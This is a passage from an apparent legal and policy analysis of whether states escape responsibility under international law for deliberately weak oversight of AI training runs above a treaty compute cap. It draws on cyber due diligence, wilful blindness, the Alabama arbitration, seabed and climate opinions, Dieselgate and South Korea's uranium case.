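| United States | Has not found the state practice to support one | Not stated, but a state must take reasonable steps once notified |
| United Kingdom | Not enough state practice yet | Not stated |
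| Israel | Not at present | Not stated |
| China | States that no state shall "knowingly allow" harmful use of its territory | Not stated |

Ireland says a state that is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend a harmful operation must take reasonable measures to prevent it, but need not monitor everything on its territory. It also acknowledges that governments have no shared understanding of when constructive knowledge is enough. Norway ties the test to what a state would have learned "in the normal course of events", so it would more readily blame a government for missing well-known malware than something new and sophisticated. Austria comes nearest to addressing deliberate weakness. It measures a state against an average "good government" acting in good faith, and says that due diligence includes building minimum infrastructure and capacity.

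Kreuzer points out that only New Zealand has explicitly rejected constructive knowledge, but states agree less than this suggests. The American, British and Israeli governments doubt that the duty exists, so they have no need to reject a particular test of knowledge. The United States and China matter most to a compute cap, and neither has accepted a should-have-known standard in the positions that CCDCOE quotes. It would be a mistake to assume that either would readily accept one for AI.

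Still, some of the objections are weaker when applied to AI training. Israel argues that due diligence suits environmental law, where a state typically oversees the polluting power plant, better than it suits cyberspace, which is mostly private and decentralised. AI training above the cap is also private, but it resembles the power plant in that it takes place in fixed buildings, on thousands of specialised chips. The other common objection is that a duty to monitor would lead to mass surveillance, and Kreuzer agrees that monitoring all online activity would violate human rights. But a government could learn most of what it needed to know about large training runs by questioning a limited number of firms. The cyber debate therefore gives treaty drafters a reasonable case for asking more of states, but no settled rule to copy.

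Some of these positions would support ORF's warning that monitoring can increase a state's liability. The African Union would decide what a state should have known partly by its technical capabilities, and Canada would excuse some failures to detect on similar grounds. Each new monitoring tool would then add to what a government is expected to notice. ORF wants the duty to depend on capability so that it doesn't become a burden for developing countries. That concern is justified, but if "capability" means the equipment and staff a government has, the same rule would let a rich state limit its liability by keeping both to a minimum.

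Because due diligence requires only reasonable efforts, the added risk falls mainly on governments that monitor and then fail to act, but it also falls on honest, overworked ones. An agency that has a firm's power records but hasn't read them is more exposed than one that never asked for them. Austria's comparison with an average good government would reduce this problem, because a state with no monitoring would face the same standard.

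### Wilful blindness

English criminal law treats a wilfully blind person as if he knew, but the test for wilful blindness is fairly strict. Under a definition Moynihan quotes, the person must have suspected the fact, realised it was probable, and held back from confirming it because he wanted to be able to deny knowledge.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A* (2011) set out the American test for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Both requirements go beyond recklessness and negligence. Pentalpha had copied its competitor SEB's deep fryer, then had a lawyer evaluate its product without telling him it was a copy. The Court held that this evidence was sufficient for a jury to find that Pentalpha met both requirements. A government would be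 in much the same position if it suspected a particular data centre and commissioned a review of the AI industry that left that site out. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) observed that the ruling allowed wilful blindness to replace actual knowledge, potentially in every federal crime that requires knowledge.

In international law, wilful blindness has come up mainly in debates about states that help other states break the law. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that aids another's wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances. Neither the article nor the Commission's commentary mentions wilful blindness. Moynihan defines it as a deliberate effort to avoid knowledge of illegality "in the face of credible evidence", and concludes that it meets the knowledge requirement.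 Public evidence is not automatically enough, since a government may not have seen it or may have good reason to dispute it. But a state should not escape responsibility by avoiding court judgments, reports of fact-finding commissions or the findings of independent monitors.

Moynihan does not think constructive knowledge would be enough under Article 16. During the drafting, the Netherlands proposed adding "or should have known", but the Commission did not adopt this. For the same reason, she finds no general duty to make enquiries. A state that fails to enquire despite credible evidence risks a finding that it turned a blind eye, but a state with no such evidence need not enquire. In support she cites *Blaškić*, a war crimes case in which the appeal judges distinguished a commander who deliberately refrains from finding out from one who negligently fails to, which is also the difference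 between strategic underinvestment and neglect.

None of this applies directly to the host of an illegal training run, because Article 16 is about aid to another state and here the wrongdoer is a private firm. Weak oversight is also an omission, and according to a reply to Moynihan in Just Security, an online law journal, there is comparatively little case law on the article and it is unclear whether it covers omissions at all. A complaining government could at most argue by analogy that "knowingly" in the Corfu rule, or in a compute treaty, should include wilful blindness. That is a good argument, and a court would probably be sympathetic.

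But the analogy only helps against a government that already suspects something. Suppose a government decides against an AI inspectorate when the largest firm in the country owns a few hundred chips. It has nobody to suspect and no credible evidence to avoid. It may expect that some firm will eventually break the cap, but it doesn't believe there is a high probability that a particular violation exists. On the definitions above, the decision is not wilful blindness, even if the reasons for it are cynical. The same government is in a weaker position a few years later if firms have bought tens of thousands of chips, newspapers are reporting on suspiciously capable models and the AI office still has six staff. Its failure to ask eventually becomes a deliberate effort to avoid the answer, though the exact point at which this happens is unclear.

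Suspicion can also begin with low-ranking officials. Moynihan argues that if anyone whose acts count as the state's own has the relevant knowledge, the state has it too, even if the minister does not. The state could therefore have that knowledge because a customs officer or a junior member of the AI office has it, even if they tell nobody. Ministers who want deniability have to keep the whole administration uninformed, which is harder than staying uninformed themselves.

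Foreign governments can give a state reason for suspicion by sending it a warning. Even the United States, which doubts that there is a general duty, accepts that a state must take reasonable steps once it is notified of harmful cyber activity. Austria's example of a breach is a government that receives such a notice, rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. A notice about an AI firm would have a similar effect on a government that had never set up any way of identifying suspicious conduct by such firms. The notice would have to be credible enough that ignoring it would look deliberate, but it would not have to prove the violation.

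This remedy works only if foreigners notice first and are willing to reveal what they know, even though doing so may expose their sources. It is also slow. The firm in the earlier example needed thirty days for its run, so a warning would have to reach the host within that time to stop it. A later warning would prevent the host from pleading ignorance about the firm's next run, but the model would already exist.

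## Does lacking the means to look excuse a state?

A state that can't look because it lacks the necessary law has a poor excuse, since any government can pass one. A lack of money, staff or technical skill is a better excuse, because courts may expect less of states with less capacity. That allowance is meant to be fair to poor countries, but a rich country could exploit it by keeping its capacity small.

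The oldest leading ruling on the subject concerns a warship from Liverpool.

### The *Alabama*

Britain was neutral in the American Civil War. Its Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 prohibited people in Britain from equipping warships for foreign wars without the government's permission. By the summer of 1862, a private shipyard in Liverpool had built a ship, known at first only as number 290, for an agent of the Confederate States. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, warned the British government while the ship was being built, but ministers ordered it detained too late. It left Liverpool unarmed and took on its guns near Terceira, in the Azores. As the *Alabama*, it is said to have captured and destroyed seventy American vessels, according to Dipublico's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*.

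The Act was easy to evade. In 1863 the judge in a case about another suspicious ship told the jury that the *Alabama* had not violated it, because the ship sailed unarmed and took on weapons outside British territory. The U.S. State Department's *Miscellaneous considerations*, part of the American argument in the later arbitration, criticizes British law for only being able to punish offenders through the courts. The American equivalent let the president stop a ship by force and let officials demand a bond from the owner of a suspicious one.

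British ministers considered strengthening the law and decided against it. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of correspondence and documents*, which presents the American side, traces the decision through the ministers' letters and speeches. In March 1862 the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, agreed that states should not let people within their borders violate their good faith "merely from the inefficacy of their prohibitory policy". In December, with the *Alabama* already destroying ships, he wrote that the government's lawyers thought certain amendments would give ministers more power to stop such vessels. He wanted the United States to change its law at the same time. The Americans thought their own law was strong enough but offered to discuss proposals. In February 1863 Russell told Adams that the cabinet was now satisfied with the British law too.

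Adams replied that the government should enforce the law if it was sufficient and ask Parliament to amend it if it was not. Russell answered that the law was sufficient but that "legal evidence could not always be procured", and he admitted that the affair was a scandal. Parliament did not strengthen the Act until 1870.

The government also left much of the investigation to the Americans. It promised to seize offending ships if somebody supplied the evidence, and Adams wondered in a letter home whether it expected him to find that evidence himself. By contrast, when builders in France claimed that suspicious warships were for a neutral buyer, French ministers demanded proof. The American lawyers found it hard to believe that British ministers could have been so badly deceived "if they desired to know the truth", which comes close to accusing them of wilful blindness.

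In 1871 the two countries agreed to send the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva, one of whom was Adams. Their treaty set three rules for judging Britain's conduct. The first required a neutral government to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a ship that the government "has reasonable ground to believe" will make war on a friendly state.

In *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel*, printed in The London Gazette, Britain's lawyers pointed out that Britain had accepted the three rules only for this arbitration, and not as the law in force when the *Alabama* sailed. They argued that a state is diligent enough if its laws make "proper and reasonable provision" for its duties and its officials use those laws properly. But they also wrote that diligence depends on the means of prevention with which a government "is, or ought to be, provided", which conceded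 that a state could be judged by the means it should have had.

On 14 September 1872, the arbitrators held that a neutral state must use diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that the states at war would face if it failed. Britain had ignored repeated warnings about the *Alabama* and could not justify this on "the plea of the insufficiency of the legal means of action". Four arbitrators gave that reason. The fifth, the British judge Sir Alexander Cockburn, agreed for separate reasons that Britain had failed in the case of the *Alabama*, but he refused to sign the award.

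The tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold, by four votes to one. This single sum covered all the American claims, including losses caused by the *Alabama* and two other cruisers, the *Florida* and the *Shenandoah*.

The ruling on the *Shenandoah* is less helpful to anyone complaining about weak oversight. She left London as a merchant ship, the *Sea King*, and became a Confederate cruiser near Madeira, much as the *Alabama* had armed off the Azores. The arbitrators unanimously cleared Britain of any failure over her departure. They blamed it, by three votes to two, only for what happened later in Melbourne, where she secretly recruited men. They did not explain why they treated the two ships' departures differently, but they cited American warnings about the *Alabama* and the *Florida* and none about the *Sea King*. If that was the reason, a government can still escape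 blame for a violation that nobody had reported to it.

The *Alabama* ruling is strong authority that a government cannot excuse itself by citing gaps in its own law, and the modern law of treaties contains a similar rule. But Britain had plenty of information about the *Alabama* and said that it lacked the power to act on it. A government with no AI inspectors lacks the information too, and the ruling is weak authority for that case because the arbitrators did not say whether a state must equip itself to find things out.

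They also made no finding about why the law was weak. Ministers had chosen not to change it, but they said this was because the Americans should change their law as well and Britain should not legislate to please a foreign government. Nothing in the letters shows that they wanted to avoid knowing about Confederate ships. The lack of a finding on motive is encouraging for a complaining government, because Britain lost without anyone having to prove what its ministers intended.

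### A duty to supervise private firms

More recent rulings go further and require states to watch what private firms are doing. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over the effects of pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) interpreted the two countries' treaty on protecting the river. It held that due diligence requires suitable rules, "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and administrative control over public and private operators, such as "the monitoring of activities undertaken by such operators". *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), quotes this key passage from the ICJ's ruling.

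In practice, a state needs both a law for firms to obey and officials who check that they obey it. A government that banned training runs above a compute cap but never visited a data centre would have only the law.

The ICJ also held that a state planning works that might affect the river fails to exercise due diligence if it does not first assess their environmental impact. A state that skipped the assessment could not defend itself by saying that it expected no harm, because it had a duty to find out. The court said that general international law may now require such assessments whenever a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. But that law does not specify what an assessment must contain, the court added, so a government that preferred not to learn much could commission a superficial one.

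The 2011 opinion is about mining the seabed beyond any country's waters. A private company can do this only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company obeys the rules. The tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber read this as a duty "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". It rejected the idea that a sponsor is liable for every violation, but it also thought it unsatisfactory to say only that a private company's acts are not the state's own.

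ITLOS said that this effort requires the sponsor to pass laws and take administrative measures that make the company's obligations enforceable, which may include "enforcement mechanisms for active supervision". The state must keep these measures in force and up to date for as long as the company has its mining contract. A private agreement between the state and the company is not enough, partly because outsiders might never see it and so could not check whether the state had done its duty. By analogy, a government that supervised its AI firms only through voluntary commitments would fall short.

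The requirement that laws be in force throughout is particularly useful against deliberately weak oversight. Under the ICJ's approach to genocide, a state breaches its duty to prevent the crime only once the crime happens, but a sponsoring state with no mining law is in breach as soon as the contract begins. The Chamber confirmed that a state can break its obligations without causing any damage. If a compute treaty worked the same way, other countries could complain about an empty AI office before any firm had exceeded the cap.

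Getting compensation would be harder. The Chamber held that a sponsor pays for damage only if its own failure caused it, and that this causal link "cannot be presumed". So the victim has to show that proper supervision would have made a difference, which is difficult when there were no inspectors and nobody knows what they would have found. If the sponsor did everything required of it and the company can't pay, the victim may get nothing. The Chamber could only suggest a trust fund for such losses.

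In July 2025 the ICJ applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that a state may be responsible for "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions. The breach is the failure to regulate, so the complaining state need not show that the government controlled the polluters or knew what each one emitted.

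The ICJ also ruled out some forms of token compliance. Under the Paris Agreement, each state prepares its own climate plan. Some governments had argued that the contents were up to them, but the ICJ held that submitting a plan is not enough if the contents are inadequate. It also held that the threat from climate change is serious enough to call for a strict standard of diligence.

However, the opinion contains little detail about private firms, as a University of Auckland commentary notes. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had been more concrete three weeks earlier. According to Völkerrechtsblog, it spelled out what states must do to regulate companies, including passing laws that require companies to do their own due diligence. Both courts gave advisory opinions, as did the Seabed Chamber. Such opinions carry weight but do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case.

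### Capacity a state lacks and capacity it declined to build

What counts as due diligence also varies between states. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a statement of environmental principles, states should take precautions "according to their capabilities", and some governments have said much the same about cyber operations.

Suppose two countries each have three officials who can interpret the records of an AI training run. One can't afford a fourth, while the other spends billions subsidising its AI industry. If a court considers only what each government could have done with its three officials, it will treat both with the same leniency, and the rich country will have reduced its legal duties by choosing not to hire more.

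Whether a lack of means excuses a state depends on what counts as its means. In the climate opinion, the ICJ asked whether a state had made its best efforts "by using all the means at its disposal", a phrase similar to one it had used about Albania in the Corfu Channel case. Those means could be only the state's existing inspectors and equipment, or they could also include its budget, its power to legislate and the experts it could hire. The wider reading seems better, because a government with money to spare plainly has the means to employ inspectors, but the ICJ did not have to choose between them.

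The Seabed Chamber of ITLOS faced a closely related problem. If poor states had lighter duties, mining companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there to get weaker supervision. The Chamber called such states sponsors "of convenience", by analogy with the flags of convenience that shipowners use to avoid strict rules. It concluded that the general duties of a sponsor apply equally to developed and developing states, and said that poor states should receive assistance, including training, to help them meet the same standard.

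This solution removes much of the incentive to stay weak, because a state can't reduce its legal duties by keeping its capacity low. It also means a court doesn't have to decide whether a government is poor, careless or calculating. But poor states must find the money or assistance they need, or give up sponsoring companies. That may be acceptable for seabed mining, which no state has to sponsor. A poor country that wanted data centres for ordinary commercial reasons might find it harder to accept for AI.

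But the Chamber did not apply the equal standard consistently. It held that the duty to take precautions may be stricter for developed states, because the mining regulations refer to the Rio Declaration, which mentions states' capabilities. It also held that precaution is part of every sponsor's general duty of due diligence. Capacity therefore affects the general duty, at least when the risks are uncertain.

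According to the Chamber, what matters in that case is how much expertise and technical capability in the relevant field is "available to a given State". This test is more demanding than asking whether a state is developed or developing, so a middle-income country with a strong AI industry could not plead general poverty. A country whose firms train frontier models has the necessary knowledge within its borders, even if nobody in its AI office has it, and a court could reasonably call that knowledge available to the state. The court could also decide that knowledge inside private firms isn't available to a government that has no power to ask for it, but that would reward the government for its weak law. The *Alabama* ruling is a good reason to reject this second reading.

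None of these decisions expressly distinguishes capacity that a state lacks from capacity that it declined to build. The British lawyers' phrase about the means a government "ought to be" provided with comes closest, but they were arguing for the losing side. The ICJ's remark in 2025 that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" helps against a country that has grown rich and still claims the allowances of a poor one, but it does not address a country that was rich all along.

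The Seabed Chamber's requirement of good faith could fill the gap, since a government that leaves its inspectorate empty to avoid learning about violations is hardly making its best efforts. But an accuser would have to prove that motive, which a careful government would conceal. The Chamber also required a sponsoring state's measures to be reasonable and not arbitrary. A court can judge that without proving motive, by asking what a government with those resources would normally have built. Austria's proposal to compare states with an average good government would set a similar test for cyber operations, although it is one country's position and not a court ruling. A treaty could avoid the difficulty by specifying the required level of capacity.

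### Applying these duties to frontier AI

The host of the illegal training run has a six-person AI office, no reporting law and no right to enter a data centre. The draft treaty requires each party not to permit runs above the cap. If a court read this as a duty to make best efforts, as the Seabed Chamber read "responsibility to ensure", the host would struggle to defend its laws. It could have enacted a reporting requirement and a power of entry at little cost, and the *Alabama* arbitrators rejected the excuse that the law was too weak.

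It is harder to judge whether having only six staff excuses the state. Six might be the most a poor country's government could manage, but so few would look unreasonable in a rich country, particularly because the standard of diligence rises with the risk and the parties had thought large training runs risky enough to need a treaty. Even then, the foreign government might struggle to show that a better office would have discovered the run within its thirty days.

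States have not agreed to any such cap, so it also matters whether they have a duty to regulate AI without one. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that they do. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but Druzin and colleagues say it is generally accepted that the risk is above zero. They then apply the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that the principle, combined with the right to life in human rights law, gives states a positive obligation to regulate AI before the danger is proven.

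The Seabed opinion supports part of this argument. The Chamber held that a sponsor breaches its duty of diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is incomplete. By that standard, a government could not ignore AI risk simply because experts disagree about it. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That result probably counts as a plausible indication.

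But the argument goes well beyond what the courts have decided. The Chamber was interpreting regulations that made precaution binding on sponsors of seabed mining, and it saw only "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law" more generally. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours are still debated. The duty to prevent cross-border harm that the ICJ applied in 2025 concerns the environment, and most of the harms people fear from AI are not environmental. Under these authorities, a state has a clearer duty to control emissions from a data centre's power supply than to find out what model the data centre is training.

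Human rights treaties mainly oblige a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction, so a foreign government relying on them to complain about an AI risk to the whole world would need an additional argument. The precautionary principle can support both sides. A government in an AI race could reply that falling behind a hostile rival is itself a serious and possibly irreversible danger, and that precaution therefore requires it to leave its firms alone. Many people would find this reply self-serving, but the principle alone does not refute it.

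The precautionary principle raises the same capacity problem. The Rio Declaration's version applies to states "according to their capabilities" and requires only cost-effective measures. A duty to regulate AI on that basis would include the same allowance for weakness that a calculating government wants to exploit.

Even if the duty exists, it is unclear how much oversight it requires. In the climate opinion, the ICJ could limit each state's discretion because the parties had already agreed to try to keep warming to 1.5°C, so it could compare their plans with that goal. Governments have not agreed on a comparable goal for AI. A state could pass a modest AI safety law, never ask how large its firms' training runs are, and argue with some justification that it had regulated AI.

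## Is there evidence that governments have done this?

There is solid evidence from other treaties and industries that governments have failed to look for violations they had good reason to suspect. There is much less evidence that they did this in order to deny knowledge later. Records usually show what a government did not check but rarely why, and political scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about what to assume when the reason is unknown.

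### Incapacity or incentive

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states rarely break treaties on purpose. They attributed most violations to ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty's real target is private behaviour. Any government can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions it has to control power stations and drivers, which takes laws, detailed regulations, technical experts and money.

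According to Chayes and Chayes, even rich Western states have not been able to build such systems with confidence that they will work. Iraq bought supplies for its nuclear weapons programme from the United States and West Germany, where governments were presumably most willing and able to control such exports. Poor countries have more basic problems. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

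Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating and the more severe the punishment needed to prevent it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't enforce a cut of more than about 37%.

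One of their cases comes close to deliberately weak oversight. For decades, states often broke the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions, which had little power to enforce them. Monitoring catches is expensive, but the main offenders were often developed states, and Downs and colleagues report that scholars agree these states could have managed it if they had thought it in their interest. They saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other countries' fishermen would probably ignore.

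The two accounts imply different patterns. If incapacity is the main cause, weak oversight should be most common in poor countries and in a treaty's early years, and governments should accept help and improve. If incentives are the main cause, it should appear wherever governments benefit from violations, including in rich countries. It should also get worse as a treaty becomes stricter, and training and money should help little without penalties.

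Counting cases will not settle the dispute. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and they offer their view as a useful starting assumption. Individual treaties can still be informative. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution set clear obligations and gave the parties enough time to meet them, and states with more political capacity did not comply any better. This is some evidence against the incapacity account, though it comes from only one treaty.

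A compute cap would demand a lot of any country with leading AI firms, so the good compliance record of undemanding treaties is weak evidence of how such countries would behave. Incapacity is a more plausible explanation for non-compliance by a country that only hosts data centres. The two sides are closer than they look on one point, because Chayes and Chayes think it is perhaps appropriate to hold a state accountable if it fails even to pass the necessary laws. That would cover the host government in the earlier example.

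### Diesel cars in Europe

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union (EU), a national authority has to approve it, and approval by one country is valid in all of them. Until the recent reform, the carmaker could choose whichever authority had the lowest fees and the most relaxed reading of the rules. Inspection firms hired by the carmaker supervised the emissions test, often in the carmaker's laboratory. Since 2007, EU law had banned defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls outside the test, and member states had to enforce the ban.

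American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Californian officials questioned the company about its cars' high emissions on the road and threatened to refuse approval for its 2016 models. Volkswagen admitted in August 2015 that it had used a defeat device. On 18 September the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

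Diesels made up about 3% of the American car market and about half of European sales, according to Transport & Environment's *‘The US discovering this is really embarrassing’*. The campaign group also says that the researchers who alerted American regulators told European regulators at the same time, and that the European regulators did nothing.

A committee of the European Parliament then investigated what European officials had known, and set out its conclusions in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017). The European Commission and the national authorities had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission's research centre confirmed the gap repeatedly from 2010–2011 and discussed defeat devices in a 2013 report. Commission officials described some of its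 findings as "a clear case of hard cycle beating", meaning that a car was tuned to pass the test. American authorities had already found defeat devices in light vehicles in 1995 and in heavy ones in 1998.

No European authority searched for defeat devices before September 2015. National authorities approved cars using the standard laboratory test, which cannot reveal a defeat device on its own. A different test might not have identified one either, but it could have shown that something was wrong.

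Officials had an innocent explanation for the gap. The test was unrealistic, and carmakers tuned their engines to pass it, so emissions on the road would have been higher even without illegal software. This was partly right, because the gap affected the vast majority of diesel cars, not only Volkswagen's. But Gieseke and Gerbrandy also report that most member states, including at least Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg, had evidence of emission controls that responded to test-like temperatures, speeds and durations. The Commission justified its inaction by citing a lack of clear evidence of defeat devices. The committee rejected this, partly because "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

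Lack of capacity explains little of this. Once the scandal broke, several countries quickly ran their own tests in laboratories and on roads. Germany is rich and has a large car industry. Yet its approval authority admitted to the inquiry that it did no independent checks beyond the laboratory test, and the Dutch authority confirmed the same, according to Transport & Environment (2016). Luxembourg's authority had no test facilities of its own, and the campaign group calculated that it reviewed 3.5 test reports an hour.

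Authorities had a strong incentive to be lenient, because one that became too strict could lose business to another country's. Many of the most polluting diesels were sold in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and Transport & Environment's *National testers fail to clean up over 80% of dirty diesel cars* notes that these four countries had also approved most of them. Gieseke and Gerbrandy attribute the slow introduction of road tests partly to lobbying and to a wish to spare the industry after the 2008 financial crisis. Even after the scandal, member states imposed no penalties on carmakers and withdrew no approvals, at least up to the time of the inquiry.

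The case fits Downs and colleagues better than Chayes and Chayes, but it is not a clear example of strategic underinvestment. The inquiry did not find that officials avoided testing so that they could later deny knowledge. Checking for the software "was not on the political agenda", a phrase quoted in EUobserver's *EU states forsook oversight on car emissions*. A wish to protect carmakers is enough to explain the lack of checks, and the officials' ignorance may have been a convenient by-product.

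It is also unclear how much illegal conduct better checks would have found. According to the inquiry, most diesel vehicles seemed to use some strategy for defeating the test. But in July 2026 the UK High Court rejected most of the claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and the Peugeot-Citroën group (Vimal, 2026, *Carmakers win bulk of first UK High Court diesel emissions ruling*). High emissions on the road do not prove that a carmaker broke the law, and it would be unfair to accuse regulators of ignoring violations that did not occur.

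### Did the reform work?

The EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, which sets a minimum number of vehicle tests for each member state. In the version published by EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, a state must carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country with 2.8 million new registrations must carry out 70 tests, and at least a fifth of these, or 14, must check emissions. A country with 100,000 registrations must carry out five tests of any kind.

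The authority that checks cars on the market must work independently of the one that approves them. It can enter firms' premises and demand access to their software. A state without a suitable laboratory can arrange for another member state to do its tests, or pay the Commission to do the emissions tests. This removes much of the excuse that a state lacks the capacity to test.

The Commission must also test vehicles itself, at its own expense, and publish the results. It tells the countries concerned before it starts, but they can't veto the tests. It also assesses the national approval authorities, including by rechecking a random sample of their approvals. As a result, a national authority that ignores a violation can no longer be sure that nobody else in Europe will check.

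There is little evidence on the results, but the Commission has used its new powers. The Joint Research Centre's *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report* covers its safety checks from February 2019 to the end of 2021. The effectiveness of the national checks depends on the member states, and carmakers may find ways around the new tests, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain, warn Auditors*. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Dieselgate* points out that cars can still pollute heavily in driving conditions that the road test does not cover.

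Member states have also been slow to tell the Commission how they are applying the new procedures, which the regulation required all of them to do by 1 September 2025. In May 2026 the journalist Peter Teffer asked the Commission for everything it had received, and noted from its reply that only three member states had reported (Teffer 2026). The others may well be doing their tests, and failing to report is a much smaller fault than failing to inspect cars. But the Commission was supposed to base its 2026 evaluation of the regulation on those reports, so even a precise duty to check can leave outsiders unsure what governments are doing.

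### South Korea's undeclared uranium

In August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, that some of its scientists had enriched uranium without declaring it. The government said it had not known.

The scientists worked at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state body in Daejeon. In early 2000 they used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium. The IAEA's director general reported in November 2004 that the average enrichment was about 10% and the highest 77%. The peak figure was alarming because weapons designers generally want about 90%, but the sample contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. The IAEA's rough measure of what a first bomb would need is 25 kilograms, over a million times as much.

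The institute's experiments came to light because officials were preparing South Korea's first declaration under its Additional Protocol. This agreement, which had recently come into force, obliges the state to tell the IAEA more about its nuclear research and to give inspectors wider access. The IAEA's investigation also covered older undeclared work, including the separation of less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s.

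On 26 November 2004 the IAEA's board of governors called South Korea's failure to report these activities a matter of serious concern. It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments were continuing, and that South Korea had cooperated. The board neither formally found that South Korea had violated its obligations nor referred it to the United Nations Security Council.

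The government may well not have known about the experiments. A few scientists could do the work quickly with equipment the institute already had, and the result was far too small to be of military use. The government also reported the work voluntarily and let inspectors investigate. But a government that had known for years might have done the same, because inspectors had a better chance of finding the experiments themselves once the Additional Protocol was in force.

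South Korea's domestic controls were weak. Until October 2004, the national centre responsible for nuclear controls was attached to the institute that had done the experiments. The government then moved this work to a separate agency. The earlier arrangement looks like neglect, and there is no public evidence that anyone designed it to keep ministers uninformed.

The case is also an imperfect guide to private AI firms. The institute belonged to the state, so a complaining government could try to attribute the institute's conduct to the state. That argument would probably fail for a private firm. Also, 200 milligrams of uranium is much easier to overlook than a data centre with 4,000 AI chips.

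### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people avoid information that would make selfishness uncomfortable. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between option A, which gave them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which gave each of them $5. When participants could see all the amounts, 74% chose B.

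In a second version, the chooser still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but the stranger's payments were hidden. They were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, with the stranger getting $5 from A and $1 from B. The chooser could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44% did not click. Among participants whose hidden payments were the same as in the first version, only about 38% chose B. Apparently, many people who would have shared if they had known the consequences took the extra dollar when they could avoid knowing.

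Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues (2023) combined the results of many such experiments in *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of participants avoided information that was easy to get. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. They found evidence that some people use ignorance as an excuse to keep a good opinion of themselves. Others may have been inattentive, or may not have cared about the stranger either way.

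This makes it more believable that individual officials might underinvest strategically. A minister who suspects that a report will be unwelcome may put off reading it, much like a participant who doesn't click the button. But the experiments can't show how often governments behave this way. The participants chose alone, with a few dollars at stake, and clicking the button was free. Hiring inspectors costs money, and the decision passes through ministries, budgets and legislatures, where somebody may object or leave a record.

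The motive is different too. Nobody in the original experiment punished a selfish choice, so ignorance could protect only the participant's conscience or self-image. A government seeking deniability is worried about what others can prove. An official might be comfortable knowing about an illegal training run as long as no foreign government could find out, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about such an official. Most participants in the meta-analysis also looked, so a government staffed by similar people would include many people who wanted to know.

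### Signs that weak oversight is a choice

Verifiers will rarely see a memo in which ministers decide to stay ignorant, so they have to rely on indirect signs. The easiest to check is whether the oversight budget is small relative to what the state can afford. If it is, that is good evidence that poverty doesn't explain the weak oversight, but poor evidence of whether the weakness is deliberate or the result of neglect.

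A verifier learns more from a comparison with the same government's work in other fields. In the diesel case, EU rules on defeat devices were stricter for heavy vehicles than for cars, and manufacturers of heavy vehicles had to disclose how their emission controls worked. Gieseke and Gerbrandy could not establish why the Commission had not extended the stricter rules to cars. The reason might be lobbying or inertia, but it can't be that nobody had thought of such rules.

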